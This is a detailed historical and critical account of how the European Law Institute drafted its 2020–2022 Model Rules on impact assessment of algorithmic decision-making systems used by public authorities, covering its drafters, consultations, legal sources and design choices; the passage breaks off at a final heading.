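# How the European Law Institute Drafted Its Model Rules on Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Public Administration

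## The European Law Institute and the launch of the project, 2020

The European Law Institute (ELI) is an independent association of lawyers that drafts model laws and recommendations for Europe. In 2022 it published 16 model articles on the software that public authorities use to make decisions or to help officials make them. ELI calls such software an algorithmic decision-making system (ADMS), a term that covers programs without machine learning as well as artificial intelligence. These Model Rules would require an authority to carry out an impact assessment, a documented study of likely benefits and harms, before using a system that poses a substantial risk. According to ELI's project page, *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, the work ran from May 2020 to February 2022.

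### ELI and its procedure

ELI was founded on 1 June 2011 as a non-profit association under Belgian law. Its founders were inspired by the American Law Institute, which has served a similar purpose in the United States since 1923. According to *About ELI*, it now has about 1,800 individual members and 180 institutional ones, including the European Parliament and the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its secretariat is at the University of Vienna, and the university, the city and the EU institutions support it. ELI's *Articles of Association* (2025) require Fellows, the individual members with a vote, to speak and vote on their own convictions and not for any stakeholder.

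ELI cannot legislate. A model rule looks like a statute, with definitions and numbered articles, but it binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. A parliament can copy the whole text, adopt one article or ignore it. Under the *Revised ELI Project Guidelines* (2018), which applied when this project began, a project should produce something that legislators or judges can use directly, and should take account of Europe's different legal traditions. The procedure matters because a model rule's weight depends on the quality of the text and on who supported it.

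ELI's Executive Committee puts proposals to the Council, the elected body that adopts projects and approves their results. When the Council adopts a project, it appoints a Project Team, including the Reporters who lead the drafting, and an Advisory Committee of experts. It adds two or three of its own members to that committee as Assessors, who follow the project and report on its quality. Projects normally also have a Members Consultative Committee, which any ELI member may join. The Reporters have to consult both committees on drafts as they go.

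The finished draft then needs approval from the Council and the Fellows. The Council can approve the draft or send it back, but cannot approve it conditionally. If the Council sends it back, the Reporters may reject the advice they receive, but must explain why if it came from the Council, the Assessors or the Senate, a consultative body of senior figures. Once the Council approves the draft, the Fellows decide by a simple majority of those who vote, with a tie counting as rejection. ELI may publish the text as its own position only after both approvals.

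### The problem the project took up

Paul Craig, an Oxford law professor and one of the project's three Reporters, set out the problem at a webinar in November 2021, which ELI summarised in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Public Administration* (2021). Public administration is very old, he argued, and the bodies that exercise it have varied over time and between countries, but a human being always took the decision, and anyone could trace it to that person or to the organisation. Now an algorithm takes some decisions wholly or partly. A system that goes on learning may move away from what its designer put in, making it hard to say who is responsible for the result. Craig's abstract in *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) starts from the same history.

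Put that strongly, the argument goes too far. When an authority uses an ADMS, citizens still know which authority issued the decision, but there may be no one inside it who can explain why the decision came out as it did. This narrower claim better fits Craig's further remark that people often learn an ADMS was involved only when something has gone wrong, and then have to work backwards to find the fault. In a poll at the webinar, 16 of 36 respondents said they had met such systems in public administration, 13 said they had not, and 7 were unsure. The sample was tiny, but even in an audience made up mostly of lawyers, about one in five respondents could not tell whether they had met one.

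Marc Clément, a judge and another of the Reporters, gave two cases as evidence that rules like ELI's were needed. He said that authorities in the Netherlands had used algorithms to detect welfare fraud, and that the system triggered automatic debt recovery and affected 26,000 families. In the United Kingdom, an automated process downgraded school-leavers' A-level results in the summer of 2020, after the pandemic had stopped the exams. ELI's summary cites no inquiry or official finding for the figure of 26,000 or for the description of debt recovery as automatic, so both claims depend on what Clément said at a public event. His argument also assumes that a prior assessment would have caught the faults, which the two cases alone cannot establish.

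Neither case should be read as the origin of the project. The A-level results came out in August 2020, three months after ELI's Council had adopted the project, and ELI's notices about it from that spring mention neither case. ELI gives more general reasons on its project page. Public administration handles more data than most private bodies do and must act within the law and meet the standards of good administration, so an opaque or discriminatory system causes particular trouble there.

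### The Council meeting of February 2020

The project began at a Council meeting in Vienna on 20 and 21 February 2020, which ELI's *Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2020) record in full. The Council spent the first day on existing projects, several of which were in difficulty. The team on blockchain and smart contracts was still developing its methodology. Reiner Schulze, a Council member, was enthusiastic about the project on access to digital assets but sceptical about how long it was taking.

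The next morning, ELI's President, Christiane Wendehorst, told the Council that ELI projects had "amazing people and topics", but that these did not turn into an "operative part", meaning the actual rules. The Executive Committee proposed a two-stage procedure to fix this. A team would first have up to a year for a feasibility study. It would then present preliminary findings, a representative sample of the rules and an outline of the rest, and ELI's bodies would decide whether to go on.

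ELI had already done feasibility studies "from time to time" to screen ideas, according to an older page, *ELI Projects and Other Activities*. The change was to make the study a regular first stage, which the guidelines then in force did not provide for. Most of the Council members who spoke on the change supported it. Aneta Wiewiórowska-Domagalska worried that serious jurists would not sign up for work that ELI might soon drop. Wendehorst answered that a study should be worth having in itself, even if the conclusion was that it was too early for model rules.

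Clément, a former member of the Executive Committee, presented the AI proposal after lunch. Wendehorst added that ELI would organise external funding for it. The Council discussed the proposal and voted, and Wendehorst told Clément that he could go ahead with a feasibility study. The minutes contain no other details about the proposal, such as the arguments for or against it, the vote count or the name of a funder. They are more detailed on other items from that day. On a proposal about corporate sustainability, for example, they include Lord Thomas's concern that tying up capital could hurt liquidity. The AI proposal may have met no serious objection, or the minute-taker may have left the objections out.

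It is also unclear whose idea the project was. The Executive Committee had twelve topics to choose from, and had convened expert groups in 2019 while members sent in their own suggestions. Clément presented the proposal, but the minutes do not show whether he thought of it himself or took up something an expert group had started.

The formal act is a single page, ELI's *Council Decision CD 2020/8 on the Adoption of Feasibility Studies* (2020), dated 21 February. With it the Council adopted five studies under three headings:

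- Rule of Law in the 21st Century: fundamental constitutional principles; the role of courts in family and succession matters; conflict of laws for companies.
- Law and Governance for the Digital Age: AI and public administration.
- Sustainable Life and Society: corporate sustainability, financial accounting and share capital.

The AI study was called "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Public Administration: Developing Impact Assessments and Public Participation for Digital ...". The page has no reasons, team or deadline on it, but the title shows that the proposers had settled on impact assessment as the instrument, alongside public participation, before the team held its first recorded meeting. The papers from the launch contain no record of the drafters weighing assessment against alternatives such as a ban or a licensing scheme.

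### From feasibility study to project

ELI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Public Administration* lists three remote team meetings during the study, on 30 March, 14 April and 28 April 2020. A short ELI notice, *Finalisation of the AI and Public Administration Feasibility Study* (2020), describes the first two. At those meetings, the team worked on finishing the study, discussed how to organise itself and considered "certain conceptual issues", which ELI did not specify.

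On 14 April the study had not yet gone to the Council. By 28 April the team had submitted it with a project proposal, and the Council was voting, as ELI reported in *Work on the ELI Feasibility Study on AI and Public Administration Advances* (2020). The first stage therefore took under ten weeks, although the Executive Committee had allowed up to a year. ELI does not appear to have published the study, and this is the most serious gap in the record of the launch. If the team supplied sample rules, as the new procedure called for, those rules would show how much of the final text existed in April 2020 and how much came from the later consultations.

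At the meeting of 28 April the team compared two kinds of impact assessment already in EU law. One was the environmental impact assessment under Directive 2011/92/EU, which requires projects likely to have significant effects on the environment to be assessed before a national authority approves them. Annex I of the directive lists projects that always need an assessment, such as motorways and nuclear power stations. For the projects in Annex II, which include wind farms and urban developments, each member state decides whether an assessment is needed, either by setting thresholds or case by case. The developer writes the report, and the authority consults the public and other bodies. The authority must take the results into account, but it may still approve a harmful project.

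The other was the data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, must carry one out before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. It asks the people affected for their views only "where appropriate" and has no general duty to publish the result. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, it must consult the data protection authority before processing begins. The article does not cover systems that process no personal data.

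The Council adopted the full project on 7 May 2020, according to ELI's *Newsletter May* (2020). *Council Decisions 2020* (2020) lists this as Decision 2020/12, approving the feasibility study "to Proceed as an ELI Project". The Council was already voting in late April and its next scheduled meeting was in September, so its members presumably voted by email, which would leave no minutes of a debate.

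This was the first of the five studies from February to become a project. Three more followed later in the year, at least one of them with conditions. Under ELI's *Council Decision CD 2020/21 on a Project* (2020), the Council let the study on constitutional principles proceed on 8 September only on condition that its proposers tighten the focus, make the team more diverse, state whether the project was prescriptive or descriptive, and explain how they would handle diverging views. The title of that decision uses only the word "Approval", as does the title of Decision 2020/12 on the AI study, so the title alone does not prove that the AI study was approved without conditions.

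ELI announced that the project would produce model rules and was due to finish in December 2021. Its stated aim was to improve citizens' confidence in the technology through solid safeguards, without hindering innovation. ELI's Council then appointed three Assessors on 12 June, in *Council Decision CD 2020/15 on the Appointment of Assessors* (2020). The project kept its original title to the end, and the Council still used it in *Council Decision CD 2022/2* (2022) when approving the final text, by then called the Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems.

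The first meeting of the project proper took place on 26 May 2020. The team discussed the general structure of the rules and reviewed existing standards for impact assessment: the GDPR again, EU documents on AI, and initiatives in Canada, Germany and the UK. ELI named only the countries, but the Canadian initiative is easy to identify as the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments must complete under a 2019 directive on automated decision-making. It is a questionnaire whose score places a system on a level from 1 (lowest impact) to 4. According to a Canadian member of Parliament's summary on openparliament.ca, the results must be public, and departments must update them when a system's functions or scope change. Of the three assessments, it is the closest to ELI's subject because it deals only with automated decisions by government. However, it is a policy that the Canadian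 government imposed on its own departments, not a law enacted by a legislature.

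## The drafters, their advisers and the road to approval, 2020–2022

Nine people wrote the Model Rules, 18 advised them, and another 45 could comment on drafts. The 2022 report by Craig and his colleagues names them all and lists most of the team's meetings. ELI does not appear to have published any drafts, advisers' written comments or minutes of the committee meetings. Evidence of who influenced the text therefore comes mainly from the minutes of ELI's Council, which discussed the project at least three times during the drafting, and from short news items on ELI's website.

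### The Project Team

Marek Wierzbowski, a Polish lawyer and professor, chaired the team. The three Reporters were Marc Clément, a judge at a French administrative court; Paul Craig of Oxford; and Jens-Peter Schneider, a law professor at Freiburg. Clément had presented the original proposal to the Council. Craig and Schneider had worked together before as two of the editors of the ReNEUAL Model Rules on EU Administrative Procedure, in which a network of public lawyers set out, article by article, how EU bodies should make rules and take decisions.

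Schneider's chair covers European administrative, information and environmental law, according to Schneider's slides for a European Commission conference in June 2022. The environmental and data protection assessments that the team compared in April 2020 fall within those fields. That may help explain why the team turned to them so early, though any EU lawyer looking for a precedent would probably have started with them too.

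The other five members were Franz Merli, an Austrian professor; Karolina Wojciechowska, a Polish attorney and assistant professor; Katarzyna Ziółkowska, a Polish doctoral candidate; Jonathan Dollinger, a German doctoral candidate; and Daniel Le Métayer, a French computer scientist. Dollinger's title was "Person With the File", which suggests that he kept the working draft. The report lists none of the nine members as an official of an authority that would have to carry out the assessments.

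Six of the nine drafters attended all 17 team meetings listed in the report, and Craig and Dollinger missed one each. Le Métayer, the only computer scientist, attended one. Olivia Tambou, a French associate professor who was formally an adviser, attended seven of the first nine meetings and none after January 2021. Attendance is a rough guide to influence, since Le Métayer could have commented in writing, but on this record the drafters who attended regularly were all lawyers.

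### Advisers and Assessors

Four of the 18 members of the Advisory Committee were Assessors from the Council. Of the other 14, seven were university professors from Denmark, France, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Three were senior judges: Fabrizio Cafaggi of the Italian Council of State, Péter Darák of Hungary's supreme court and William McKechnie of Ireland's. The remaining four worked for European institutions. Joanna Goodey and David Reichel were at the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and Yannick Meneceur was at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Alexia Maniaki-Griva headed the unit for advance impact assessment in the European Parliament's research service.

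According to a note in the report, its views are not those of the bodies for which team members and advisers also acted, so the presence of two staff members from the Fundamental Rights Agency does not show that the agency endorsed the text. The committee had more legal knowledge than experience of running these systems. Its listed members included nobody from a benefits office, a tax authority or a software supplier, all of which would have to produce or contribute to the assessments, and nobody from a campaign group for the people affected.

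It is unclear how the project came to have four Assessors when ELI's guidelines provided for only two or three. The ELI Council appointed three in *Council Decision CD 2020/15* (2020): Philip Moser, a British barrister; Ilaria Pretelli, a legal adviser in Switzerland; and Fryderyk Zoll, a professor in Germany and Poland. The report also lists Pascal Pichonnaz, a Swiss professor who became ELI's President in September 2021.

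No public decision appointing Pichonnaz has been found. ELI's minutes of February 2021, *Draft Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2021) of 5 July and minutes of 1 December all record appointments of Assessors, but none for this project. There are two plausible reasons for adding him. First, in December 2021 ELI wanted at least one member of its new Executive Committee among the Assessors of every project, and the Council appointed committee members to three other projects. Second, Moser is missing from the list of Council members in ELI's *2022 Activity Report*, so ELI may have wanted a third Assessor who still sat on the Council. ELI could have added Pichonnaz at any time between June 2020 and the publication of the report.

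The Members Consultative Committee was the largest group. In slides for a webinar in April 2022, Craig and the team said it had 45 members. That matches the report's list of 42 individuals plus three representatives of the Council of the Notariats of the European Union, an association of notaries. More than half of the individuals were academics, five were judges and one was a specialist in public procurement. Most worked in the EU, but others were in Brazil, Mauritius, South Africa, Turkey and the UK.

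Committee members decide for themselves how much time to give, and Reporters typically send them drafts at least twice a year, according to a call for volunteers in ELI's *Newsletter* (2022). The 45 listed members therefore had the chance to comment, but the list does not record which of them did.

### The meetings, 2020–2021

The team did all its recorded work by video call. The report lists 17 team meetings between April 2020 and November 2021. It also lists three meetings with the Advisory Committee, on 27 October 2020, 29 June 2021 and 27 October 2021, and two with the Members Consultative Committee, on 24 November 2020 and 3 November 2021. ELI's events page has the same dates for the committees but differs on the team's own meetings:

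- The report starts with a meeting on 15 April 2020. The events page has meetings on 30 March and 14 April instead, and ELI's notice from 14 April 2020 supports those dates.
- The events page has two further meetings, on 13 October 2021 and 9 February 2022.
- On the events page, the Advisory Committee meetings of October 2020 and June 2021 were also team meetings.

According to the events page, the team met 22 times. The omitted meeting of 13 October 2021 is the one that matters for the drafting history, because the last round of consultation began two weeks later and the team was presumably settling the draft for its advisers.

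By the Council meeting of 8 September 2020, the team had a concept but was still working on the standards of assessment. According to ELI's minutes, Schneider described impact assessment as "an instrument of informed self-reflection", to be combined with structures for holding the authority accountable. The team wanted authorities to consider a system's advantages as well as its risks. Schneider expected this to be hard to coordinate with the GDPR's data protection assessment, which deals only with risks. He also mentioned that Wendehorst, then ELI's President, had asked the team to help her answer a European Commission consultation.

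Robert Bray, a Council member, advised the team not to encourage the use of AI at all. He said he was very suspicious of it because algorithms are biased and reinforce the bias, but he agreed that having some rules was a good idea. Clément replied that the team was not seeking to promote AI in the public sector. The finished rules give more cause for Bray's worry than that reply suggests. In the slides of April 2022, Craig and the team described their aim as a balance between risk management and innovation, and explained innovation as the "spread of AI in administration". Bray is listed as a member of the Members Consultative Committee, so he had other chances to press the point, but there is no public record of what he said there.

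The first consultations followed in October and November 2020. Only their dates are public. The next evidence of the draft's contents comes from the Council meeting of 11 February 2021, where Clément presented its structure and three scenarios based on the level of risk. Council members then asked several questions, which ELI's minutes record without names:

- Would the team explain how to tell a low-risk system from a high-risk one?
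- Would Article 7, then a draft article on the standards of assessment, require authorities to balance those standards against each other?
- Would the team adopt the European Commission's terminology?
- Would it consider the risk that authorities could profile citizens by exchanging data?

Clément answered that the team was still discussing Article 7 but preferred to concentrate on procedure and keep substantive standards to a minimum, because terms such as discrimination would be hard to define. The team would follow the Commission's terminology as far as it could, and could discuss profiling. In the published text, Article 7 instead covers cooperation with the suppliers of systems and data, so the team must have moved, merged or dropped the earlier article after February 2021. Without the drafts, it is impossible to tell whether the Council's question had anything to do with the change.

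The team met to discuss terminology on 23 April 2021, two days after the Commission proposed its AI regulation. They compared what their terms meant in computer science and in law, and looked at the proposal and the work of other groups, according to ELI's *AI and Public Administration Project Team Discusses Technical Aspects* (2021). It was the only meeting Le Métayer attended. In the February minutes, the systems are "Automated Decision Systems", but by July ELI was calling them algorithmic decision-making systems, the name in the final title. The change was most likely made at the April meeting. The team's 2022 slides still use the older abbreviation in places, so the drafters may not have thought the difference mattered much.

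An item on ELI's "Project Team and Assessors" in an ELI news list, apparently from late May 2021, suggests that at least one Assessor joined the team around then. The report names no Assessor at the meeting of 25 May, so its attendance lists may be incomplete. After the Advisory Committee met in June, the team turned to enforcement. On 21 July it discussed the role of the supervisory authorities, complaints and legal protection, as ELI reported in *AI and Public Administration Project Team Meeting* (2021). In the same notice, ELI announced a webinar on the project for 7 September, during its annual conference, but the events page does not list one on that date.

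The advisers met for the last time on 27 October 2021 and the Members Consultative Committee a week later. Schneider told the Council on 1 December that discussion over the previous three weeks had focused on how the rules would fit with the Commission's proposal and on two questionnaires to help authorities write their reports. He did not say which of these topics the committees had raised.

### The public webinar of November 2021

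On 25 November 2021, ELI held a public webinar on the project, one of three it organised for the Conference on the Future of Europe, in which the EU consulted citizens about the Union's direction. According to ELI's minutes, Wendehorst had told the Council in July that the events should feed into that conference and focus on discussion among citizens, but she did not describe them as a consultation on the draft.

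Ninety people from 43 countries took part in the event. According to ELI's event report, 54 per cent worked in law, 20 per cent worked in education and training, and 11 per cent were students. The Reporters presented the project, and ELI then asked the audience six questions.

| Subject of the question | Number answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of AI or other ADMS in general | 42 | 23 yes, 8 no, 11 unsure |
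| Experience of such systems in public authorities | 36 | 16 yes, 13 no, 7 unsure |
| Most important risks | Not published | Discrimination, loss of privacy, and opaque decisions; less concern about cybersecurity and over-reliance by staff |
| Most important benefits | Not published | Faster decisions, more equal treatment and better decisions |
| Best ways to reduce the risks | Not published | Top choices included prior impact assessment, independent experts and judicial review |
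| Main obstacles to reliable use | Not published | Too few staff, too little hardware and a lack of expertise |

The fifth result is weak evidence of support for ELI's approach, although the team recommends all three measures. Participants had just heard the Reporters explain why they had chosen impact assessment, and ELI has not published how many people picked each option. Fewer than half of those present answered even the first question. Participants had also chosen to attend a legal institute's webinar on algorithms in government, which few members of the general public would do, so the poll cannot show what Europeans think about the subject.

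The poll is also unlikely to have changed the text. The audience had not read the rules, and people who asked to see them learned that ELI would put them online once the Council and the Fellows had approved them. Both committees had already met for the last time, and the team had held its final listed meeting of the year the day before the poll. When Clément presented the output to the Council six days after the poll, the webinar series came up in the President's report, but ELI's minutes do not mention the poll.

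During the discussion, a participant asked whether people's lack of experience with these systems was an obstacle to public participation. Schneider defended the existing draft, replying that such people may still have questions that an authority should address, and that the rules also provide for experts.

### Approval and publication

On 1 December 2021 the Council discussed a draft that the team was still revising. Pichonnaz, who chaired the meeting, asked members to raise any fundamental concerns then, because the vote would be electronic. Two of the Assessors spoke. Zoll praised the quality of the work and thought that different systems of public administration could use it. Pretelli called the drafters a "model team" but wanted more on data monitoring because of the systemic risks, though she accepted that this might be outside the project's scope. She also wanted the title to make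 the scope clearer.

Schneider replied that the team had already accepted most of her comments. He thought the title was suitable and said the introduction explained that the rules were procedural. The title stayed the same. This is the best-documented exchange between an adviser and the drafters, with a specific request and a reason for refusing it. Without the earlier drafts, nobody outside the project can tell which passages Pretelli changed or what the other 17 advisers contributed.

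The ELI Council approved the Model Rules on 22 January 2022 in Decision 2022/2. That was a Saturday, and the Council had no meeting that month, which fits the electronic vote that Pichonnaz had announced. ELI has not published the vote count. The approval came about three weeks after the project's original deadline of December 2021, a small delay given that the team drafted the entire text during the pandemic.

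Craig, one of the drafters, also sat on the ELI Council, which approved the text. He attended the newly elected Council's first meeting in September 2021, according to ELI's *Draft Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2021). Before the Council voted on other projects in December, it moved those projects' team members, including three Council members, to the online waiting room. An electronic vote has no equivalent step, and it is not known whether Craig abstained. The Council had more than 50 members, so his vote would have mattered only if the result was close.

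ELI's members still had to vote. The date, result and turnout of that vote do not appear to be public, although ELI's minutes show when members approved another project, on the data economy. According to the minutes of a February 2020 meeting, Wendehorst urged Council members to vote on a different set of model rules because it was crucial for ELI's work to receive a fair number of votes.

The vote probably took place in the six weeks after the Council's decision. The team met once more on 9 February, but ELI did not explain why in its newsletter. By 4 March, Moser's chambers had announced that ELI had adopted the rules (Monckton Chambers, *Philip Moser QC on Advisory Committee as ELI adopts Model Rules*, 2022). *Algorithmic Law* (2022), a blog post from 5 March, dates the published text to February 2022, which matches the end date on ELI's project page.

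Early praise came from people who had worked on the project. In the first 2022 issue of ELI's newsletter, Meneceur welcomed the rules as the work of "a large multidisciplinary community of experts". The note introducing him gave his post at the Council of Europe and the title of his book on AI, but did not mention that he had sat on the Advisory Committee.

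## What the drafters chose, and the reasons they gave

Craig and the team published the 16 articles with four annexes, comments on each article and, for 13 articles, a list of the laws and documents the team had used. The comments are the fullest public explanation of the rules, but the team wrote them to present an agreed text. They contain the team's final reasons and hardly anything about its disagreements, so a choice that looks unanimous may have been a compromise.

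### The procedure

The Model Rules place most duties on the implementing authority, the public body that uses or plans to use the system. If a finance ministry orders local tax offices to use a program, the ministry is responsible for the assessment, although it may delegate the work to one of the offices.

A legislature that adopted the rules would first list the systems that always need an impact assessment (Annex 1) and those that never do (Annex 2). For any other system, the authority answers a short, mostly multiple-choice screening questionnaire, and the score puts the system at low, substantial or high risk. The authority publishes its answers within two weeks. If the risk is low, it has nothing more to do. Otherwise it must complete a full assessment before deploying the system.

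In an imminent public emergency, an authority may start using a system before assessing it if the delay would significantly harm the system's purpose and be at least as risky as going ahead. It must then carry out the assessment immediately after it starts using the system. The drafters had in mind the Covid-19 pandemic, including contact tracing and vaccination appointments, and did not want the exception to cover general threats of crime or terrorism.

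The authority may begin the assessment with scoping, which means deciding which issues matter most and how much detail they need. It cannot use scoping to drop a subject altogether. It can ask the supervisory authority to do the scoping. A legislature could create this independent body for the purpose or place it within an existing regulator, such as a data protection authority.

Next comes the written assessment, which the drafters call the Article 6 report. In it the authority has to cover:

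- how the system works, what data it relies on and how well it serves the authority's legal purpose;
- its effects on individual rights, on democracy, society and the environment, and on the authority's own staff, who may trust it too much or too little;
- the measures taken on matters such as human control, accuracy, security, explanation and redress;
- the level of risk, the reasonable alternatives and the reasons why using the system would be lawful.

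Suppliers must give the authority the information it needs for this. The authority's own staff must run the final tests on equipment the authority uses, so that the report reflects real working conditions.

High-risk systems require two more steps. First, the supervisory authority appoints an independent expert board, which audits the report and can inspect the source code, the training data and the working system. The implementing authority then publishes the report and the audit, and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. It must consider the board's and the public's views and give reasons for its final opinion in an extended report. The European Law Institute reports that speakers at the November 2021 webinar justified having both steps by pointing to poor communication between technicians and policy staff, who often cannot explain what they want or test whether they got it.

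The final report stays online, with any secrets removed, while the system is in use and for at least a year afterwards. The authority must review the system if there are signs of substantial harm that it did not foresee. It must also review the system after six months of use, unless it has done so in the previous three months, and then every two years. Experts who audited the first report receive the amended one, but there is no second public consultation, which the drafters thought would be excessive for what might be minor changes. The rule doesn't distinguish between minor and major changes, however, and this is a poor reason for skipping consultation after a major one.

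People with a sufficient interest, and non-governmental organisations that meet the legal requirements, can complain to the supervisory authority that a system has had no proper assessment. The authority normally has three months to decide. Complainants can go to court if the supervisory authority rejects the complaint or misses the deadline, or if the implementing authority ignores a recommendation to stop. A person can also challenge an individual decision in court on the ground that an improperly assessed system made or supported it.

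### Where the rules came from

The drafters assembled most of this from existing law. The table gives the main sources they listed.

| Part of the Model Rules | Main sources |
|---|---|
| Screening | EU environmental assessment directive and the GDPR; Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the scored questionnaire |
| Scoping | The environmental directive and Germany's environmental assessment act |
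| Assessment questions | The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a 2020 questionnaire by an EU expert group |
| Expert audit | The same group's ethics guidelines, the environmental directive, and Canadian, British and German documents on AI |
| Public participation | The environmental directive and the ReNEUAL Model Rules |
| Repeated review | The GDPR and the Draft AI Regulation, the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 |
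| Supervisory authority | EU data protection law and the Draft AI Regulation |
| Access to courts | The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public rights in environmental matters |

The drafters changed the environmental model they borrowed. In that model, the developer writes the report and a separate authority decides, whereas under the Model Rules one authority does both. In June 2020 the team was still discussing whether the assessment should take place inside or outside the authority, according to *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper* by Schneider, Clément and colleagues. The team chose to keep it inside and to require an outside audit only for high-risk systems. The audit mainly covers the report, which the drafters said would take less time than a full audit of the system.

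ALTAI's share of the questions in Annex 4 is smaller than the drafters suggested when they wrote that they had based the questions on it and added or modified several. Of the 36 numbered questions in the standard version of the annex, 15 have footnotes citing the expert group, four have footnotes citing the Draft AI Regulation, and 17 have no footnote. Some of those 17 may also come from ALTAI, but they include the questions most specific to government, which cover benefits, good administration and alternatives for people who do not want to deal with the system.

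At least one likely source is missing from the lists: *Government by Algorithm*, a report by researchers at Stanford and New York University for a US federal agency. Schneider and colleagues relied heavily on it in their 2020 response, and took from it the idea of benchmarking a system by leaving a random sample of cases to human officials. They also warned that companies might reverse-engineer a system to manipulate its decisions, and that staff might rely on it too much or too little. All of these concerns reappear in the Model Rules. The drafters said they had consulted academic literature but left it out so that the text would read like a legislative proposal. The lists are therefore a poor guide to where the ideas came from, though they cover the legal borrowings well.

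A few mistakes in the published text may be left over from earlier drafts. The comment on scoping cites Article 16 for the supervisory authority, which is in Article 15. The comment on screening gives the wrong letter for the item on risk level, and the list of the supervisory authority's tasks skips from (g) to (i). These could be typing errors, but they would also be consistent with the late deletion of an article, perhaps the earlier draft Article 7, and some list items.

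### Terms and scope

The drafters chose "algorithmic decision-making system" over "artificial intelligence" because people often disagree about whether a program is AI, and simpler programs can also do harm. Clément added at the November webinar that technology changes too fast for a legal definition to keep up. Both are good reasons, but the chosen term covers any computational process that supports a human decision, and "decision" includes warnings, advice and secret surveillance. The drafters accepted that the term would cover antivirus software and spell-checkers, and suggested that legislatures exempt such programs in Annex 2. Until a legislature does so, officials would have to screen these programs too.

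The drafters also chose to have authorities assess benefits as well as risks. Craig and the team gave two reasons in the comments. The first is that public debate and some other assessment models concentrate on risk and neglect what these systems could improve. The second is that some authorities adopt the systems uncritically and waste money on ones that disappoint. Requiring evidence of benefits could help with both problems. The weakness is that the authority that wants the system writes the account of its benefits, and if the system poses substantial but not high risk, nobody outside the authority has to check that account before the system is used. One question in Annex 4 is whether the authority has considered how to maximise the benefits to the public, which is easy to answer with a yes, although the instructions call for meaningful explanations rather than one-word answers.

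The drafters rejected "cost-benefit analysis" as a name for the final weighing-up because it might suggest a narrow concern with economics. They preferred "necessity and proportionality", which leaves room for rights and the interests of society. They also considered making "complexity" a criterion but dropped it after unnamed AI experts told them it had no agreed definition. This is one of the few places where the comments show that outside advice changed the text.

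The team did not apply that test to every term. "Societal well-being" stayed in the rules, although they don't define it either. In 2020 the Reporters had criticised the EU expert group for requirements that were imprecise, overlapped or conflicted, which they thought a legal text should avoid. In the final comments, the drafters concede that some of the criteria in Article 6 are still unclear in legal discussion, and they explain the least clear ones. Transparency, for instance, means making a system's logic visible, perhaps by publishing the source code, while explainability means giving a meaningful explanation of an individual decision. These explanations are only in the comments, so a legislature that copied just the articles would lose them.

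The rules apply to courts only when they act as administrators. The drafters supported assessment for courts in principle and thought that a system predicting whether criminals will reoffend could do at least as much harm as one used by a ministry. They left courts out because supervision by an outside authority would conflict with judicial independence. That is a sound reason to exempt courts from outside supervision, but not from assessment. The drafters could have followed the GDPR, from which they borrowed much of their model of supervision. It applies to courts but exempts their judicial work from the data protection authority's control. Instead, the drafters advised legislators to use the rules as a blueprint for courts and adapt them carefully.

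They also wanted the rules to work without EU law. Schneider explained in the University of Freiburg's *European Regulatory Approach to Trustworthy AI in Public Administration* (2022) that this would let countries outside the EU use them. A second reason was that the team was unsure whether the EU had the power to make national authorities carry out these assessments. It left that question open, and a text that a national or regional parliament could adopt by itself avoided the problem. The rules still refer to the EU in the definition of a public authority and in a question in Annex 4 about standards published in its Official Journal. A non-EU legislature could fix both with light editing.

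### High risk and the Draft AI Regulation

The team had already chosen a risk-based approach when the European Commission published its proposal, almost a year into the ELI project. The proposal mainly led the drafters to make their rules compatible with it. They allowed authorities to reuse parts of assessments made under other laws, suggested that the public register of reports could be the one the Commission had proposed, and took some questions for Annex 4 from the Commission's draft.

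A week after the proposal was published, Schneider said that its conformity assessment, modelled on product safety checks, might need more work before it suited public authorities, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on Regulating AI* (2021). At the same event, Clément argued that public debate before an authority adopted a high-risk system could prevent misunderstandings and help the system gain acceptance. The Model Rules address both points with an assessment of the system's particular use that involves experts and the public.

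The Draft AI Regulation and the ELI Model Rules define "high risk" differently. The Draft AI Regulation classified AI by the product containing it or the area of use. The ELI drafters preferred to judge each system in its context. They argued that the Commission had to avoid overburdening private businesses, whereas government systems deserve closer scrutiny.

The Model Rules mix the two methods. A legislature can list a type of system in Annex 1 as always high risk. For other systems, the implementing authority judges the risk itself, and its judgement determines whether it faces an expert audit and a public consultation. An authority that wants to save time therefore has a reason to rate the risk "substantial" rather than "high". Even a high score at the screening stage does not bind it, because under Article 9 the extra steps depend on the risk level in the later report. The main safeguard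 is that anyone can compare the published screening answers with the final report.

### The blank annexes

The drafters left Annexes 1 and 2 empty because they considered the choice of systems political, but they suggested entries for both. For Annex 1 they proposed facial recognition, systems that decide who is eligible for social security, and certain predictive policing systems. They also encouraged legislators to go beyond the Commission's list of high-risk uses, which they thought had gaps in areas such as rail, air traffic and telecommunications. They suggested that Annex 2 include common chatbots, systems with well-known, manageable risks and, sparingly, national security systems that could not bear public scrutiny.

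Annex 3, the screening questionnaire, has only sample questions. The drafters said they lacked the technical expertise and the political legitimacy to decide how much each question should count. The point about expertise is fair, since nearly all of them were lawyers.

Under the sample values, a program would gain at least 1 point if its algorithm is a trade secret and 2 points if its effects are difficult to reverse. It would lose 1 point if the authority has consulted the affected communities about its definition of fairness.

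1 + 2 − 1 = 2

Now suppose that another authority has already assessed a very similar system. That takes off a further 8.

2 − 8 = −6

Neither total corresponds to a level of risk, because the drafters set no thresholds. They said the size of the reduction should depend on the highest possible score, so the 8 is only an illustration. But they wanted a prior assessment to outweigh any single question, reasoning that a system poses less risk once it is widely used.

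That reasoning is doubtful. A damning report on another authority's system would lower the score as much as a favourable one, because the reduction depends only on whether an assessment exists. The reasoning also conflicts with the drafters' comment on Article 6, where they warned that replacing many local decisions with a few central systems increases the damage when one of those systems fails. A legislature could fix this by giving the reduction only for a favourable assessment in a similar setting.

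### Licensing and the power to stop a system

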